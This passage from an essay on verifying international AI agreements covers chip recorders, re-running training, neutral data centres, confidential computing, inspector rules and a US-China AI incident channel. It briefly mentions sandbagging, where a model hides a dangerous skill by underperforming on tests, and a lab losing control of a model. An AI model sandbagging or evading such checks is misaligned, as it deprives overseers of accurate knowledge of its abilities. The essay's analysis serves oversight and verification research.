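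They expect to close most of this gap by making the answers exactly reproducible. The design also assumes that guards and sensors can rule out hidden radios and other routes. So far it has run only as a slow software simulation, but they think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Baker and colleagues discuss putting recorders deeper inside, on the connections between the chips. These would capture far more of the work, but each could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record only samples of the traffic. As of 2025, nobody had worked out how to reconstruct from such samples what program the chips had run.

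### Re-running a sample on a machine both sides trust

Records are useful only if someone can check them. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with certain code and data and saved a copy of the weights at regular intervals. The verifier could choose one interval at random, load the copy saved at the start of that interval onto a separate computer, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next copy.

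A match shows that the declared work would have produced that part of the model. It doesn't prove that the company did the work that way, because it might have constructed a plausible history afterwards. Baker and colleagues therefore want extra tests to rule out forgeries, though they are not sure which tests would be enough.

Matching is also inexact, because AI chips round numbers and doing the same sums in a different order gives slightly different answers. A verifier therefore has to accept small discrepancies, and a cheat can hide things in them. This problem is shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues report that running a trained model can already give identical results, down to the last bit, if the hardware and software stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that does this for a large commercial model.

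Re-running a company's work checks only the work it admits to. Power meters could help find the rest. If a building draws enough electricity for 100,000 busy chips but the declared projects account for only 70,000, the verifier can ask the company to explain the difference. According to Harack and colleagues, a thousand power readings a second from one chip can also reveal something about the data it is processing, but totals for a whole building do not pose the same danger.

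The difficult part is providing a computer that both sides can trust. Baker and colleagues describe a room within a room. The verifier supplies and runs the machines in the inner room, so it can trust their results. People the host trusts control the outer room, block radio signals and check what the operators carry out. Harack and colleagues prefer a data centre in a neutral country, which both parties would inspect and guard. Each party might keep the right to wipe or destroy the data centre's memory if someone attacked it.

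The neutral data centre would hold the weights, methods and data of every company under inspection, which would make it a prime target for spies. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that bribery could defeat the precautions, though companies already run that risk in their own buildings. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that construction could plausibly start at once, but some security problems had no publicly known robust solution. They call the centre a major crux for AI verification because several of their schemes depend on it.

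### Releasing only the answer

Inside such a facility, or on the company's own chips, an information barrier would keep the raw material from everyone and release only an agreed result. For example, if the verifier wanted to know whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, software would question the model, score its answers and report a pass or a fail.

Some recent AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which could let a verifier test a model without seeing its weights. The company puts its encrypted weights, and the verifier its encrypted questions, into a program that both have read in advance. The chip runs the program, hides each party's data from the other, and signs the result to show that it came from that program. Because the company never sees the questions, it cannot coach the model to pass.

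A pass proves only what the test measures, so a model that hid a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly on the test would pass. Harack and colleagues list this behaviour, called sandbagging, among the open problems. If the hardware works as it should, the barrier leaks very little, since each pass or fail is one bit. But a verifier that could choose its own tests and run unlimited numbers of them could learn a lot, so an agreement would have to limit the number and kind of tests.

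Confidential computing is partly ready. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes privacy software, to test a model without exposing it. But Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 security flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology and in related features, and they doubt that current chips would withstand a determined state. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics instead of trusted hardware to prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. In 2025 these still took far too much computing for large models.

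Human inspectors can follow up on something odd, which fixed tests can't, but they also remember what they see. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of an AI auditor that investigates freely and then has its memory wiped. In 2025 they did not know when AI would be capable enough to do this. Capability is a smaller obstacle now, but both governments would still have to trust the auditor, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

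### Interviewing staff

Verifiers could also question the people who work on AI projects, and large projects need many of them. The GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, the Llama 3 paper 529 and the Gemini paper 1,254, and these counts leave out many builders, technicians and suppliers. If a project broke the rules, its managers would have to keep a lot of people quiet.

Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings, narrow questions agreed in advance, and rewards for employees who report violations. None of this needs new technology, so an inspectorate could start quickly. Consistent answers across interviews would make a large conspiracy less likely but would not rule one out. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, because a state could keep witnesses away from the inspectors or give the secret work to a small, loyal group. Automation may make such groups even smaller.

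Interviews may also leak more than any other method here. An engineer explaining why a training run was legal might reveal how it worked. A foreign government would also learn from the interviews who the important people are and which of them are unhappy. Polish military intelligence used the weekly meetings at Panmunjom to pick out officers it might recruit later. A private interview with an AI engineer would give a dishonest inspector a much better opportunity, but having the employer present would defeat the interview's purpose.

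As a partial safeguard against recruitment, an inspectorate could send two interviewers of different nationalities, neither from the states in dispute, and rotate them so that neither meets the same engineer twice. However, this would also make it harder for a frightened employee to learn to trust an interviewer.

### Rules for the people

The literature on AI verification focuses mostly on devices, but the truce commissions went wrong mainly because of how governments used their delegates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left what powers an international institution should have to later research, and nobody has yet written rules for its staff.

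Inspectors could work for the governments involved, as American and Soviet inspectors did, or for an independent body. Baker and colleagues think states would more readily trust a third party not to steal, but that it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they mention a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews. Because the office would still answer to one government, the engineers being interviewed might find this arrangement more reassuring than their own government would.

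*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, security and management. These institutes have the technical staff, but they are generally part of national governments. Unless their inspectors moved to international contracts, they would be in the same position as a Canadian major in Hanoi who served both the commission and a ministry at home. An AI inspectorate could readily adopt the nuclear and chemical inspectorates' rules that inspectors are employed directly and take no instructions from governments, although those rules did not stop Iran from suspecting the IAEA.

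The rules would also have to cover what inspectors do after they leave. Harack and colleagues suggest that people who have seen sensitive material might accept a ban of several years on working for any state or leading AI company. In an extreme case, inspectors might have to live and work in isolation for years, but Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most circumstances. Even the ban would exclude an AI specialist from nearly every interesting job in the field. An inspectorate would have to compensate specialists for this or recruit people near the end of their careers.

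Inspectors should use neither the host's telephones nor a private link to their own capitals. A single outgoing line that both parties can watch, modelled on the hashing gateway, would be better. Baker and colleagues would have the host monitor both the content and the quantity of what leaves, because the host can predict much of what an honest report should contain. For a yes-or-no verdict, Harack and colleagues mention flags visible from far outside the building.

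Normally no person should see the raw data. When a machine's answer is unclear, Harack and colleagues would let a human assessor examine specific items inside the neutral data centre, with the host's consent, and send out a single bit. Microsoft and Huawei offer a commercial precedent, since they already let governments inspect source code in rooms that the companies control. But the companies do this to win customers, and a state under suspicion has no such motive.

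**Reporting.** In 1954 Ottawa told its delegates to write their reports in a form it could show to friendly governments. An AI inspectorate would need the opposite rule. Inspectors would write a single report, which would go only to the inspectorate and, perhaps after a delay, to the host. The inspectorate should also record who reads it. Governments could still send tips from their own intelligence services, and Baker and colleagues count such intelligence as a useful check in its own right. But the inspectorate should pass nothing back, as with the UN inspectors in Iraq after UNSCOM.

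These rules would constrain honest inspectors and make it easier to dismiss dishonest ones. A trained intelligence officer could still memorise what they saw, which is another reason to keep inspectors away from any information short enough to remember.

### A separate line for messages

Blair Seaborn and Janusz Lewandowski carried messages between the United States and North Vietnam because neither country had an embassy in the other's capital. The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, and in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

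ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese announcements. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese version uses "AI incidents". Neither sentence defines an incident or specifies who will answer. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that the two governments would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Before the summit, officials had discussed giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

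The channel has no inspectors. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, Institute for Security and Technology) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. If the two countries ever agree on inspections, there are good reasons to keep the channel separate from them.

Canada stayed on the Vietnam commission partly to keep its access to Hanoi. An AI inspectorate that also carried messages would have a similar reason to soften its findings, to keep its messengers' access. Messengers also learn things that inspectors shouldn't know. The Canadians, for example, learned about planned American bombing.

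AI adds a practical reason to keep emergency warnings separate from inspections. If a laboratory loses control of a model, its government may need to warn the other side within minutes. The government will hesitate if the warning goes to the people who investigate violations, since they might treat it as a confession.

Separation has a drawback, because a government could use the channel to lie. It might describe a deliberate violation as an accident, or invent an emergency so that its rival pauses work. Lewandowski's listeners faced this problem in 1966, when they could not tell whether his offer came from Hanoi. The inspectorate could help without carrying the message. Under the ordinary inspection rules, either government could ask it to check one stated fact, such as whether a particular data centre had shut down.

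### What strict limits could hide

Most proposals promise both to protect secrets and to catch cheats. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief in which the UN's Scientific Advisory Board also seeks verification that does not undermine confidentiality or competitive interests. But a host that is breaking the rules can cite the same interests to keep inspectors away from the evidence.

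The 1955 inspections of North Korean airfields were inconclusive because the hosts withheld the flight records. A badly chosen information barrier could have the same result. If the host knows exactly what the software will test, it can prepare a model that passes, and a simple "pass" gives the verifier no reason to look further.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish some of its methods, so that everyone can trust them, and keep others confidential, so that the host cannot prepare for everything. The software could also give the verifier a little more than a yes or no, for example by naming a file that looks suspicious without showing its contents.

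Some violations will be too small to detect, because power meters and sampled records have margins of error that could hide a modest secret project. These margins become more dangerous every year as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Baker and colleagues therefore think that devices outside the chips best suit the early years of an agreement. After that, states would need either more intrusive checks or better defences against whatever a small project could produce.

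The best answer to the objection is to limit access at first and widen it when something looks wrong. Baker and colleagues list steps a verifier could take, such as asking for an explanation, investigating one site closely, demanding a temporary shutdown of some chips, and imposing partial penalties. Harack and colleagues would keep human assessors for this purpose. But under their scheme the host must agree to what the assessors see, and a guilty host would refuse.

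An agreement would therefore have to penalise refusal. Baker and colleagues note that it could treat refusal as a breach in itself, and that in nuclear inspections others may presume that a state refusing to cooperate has something to hide. That presumption is risky, as the American misreading of Iraq's obstruction showed. A fairer rule would let the host refuse one form of access if it offered another that let inspectors answer the same question, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

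Delay would also help the inspected side less than it did in Korea, where it gave the North time to move its jets. An AI company could use a week's delay to remove chips or wipe drives. But if a gateway had been sending the verifier hashes of all the data that passed through it, the company would have to explain why it could no longer produce that data.
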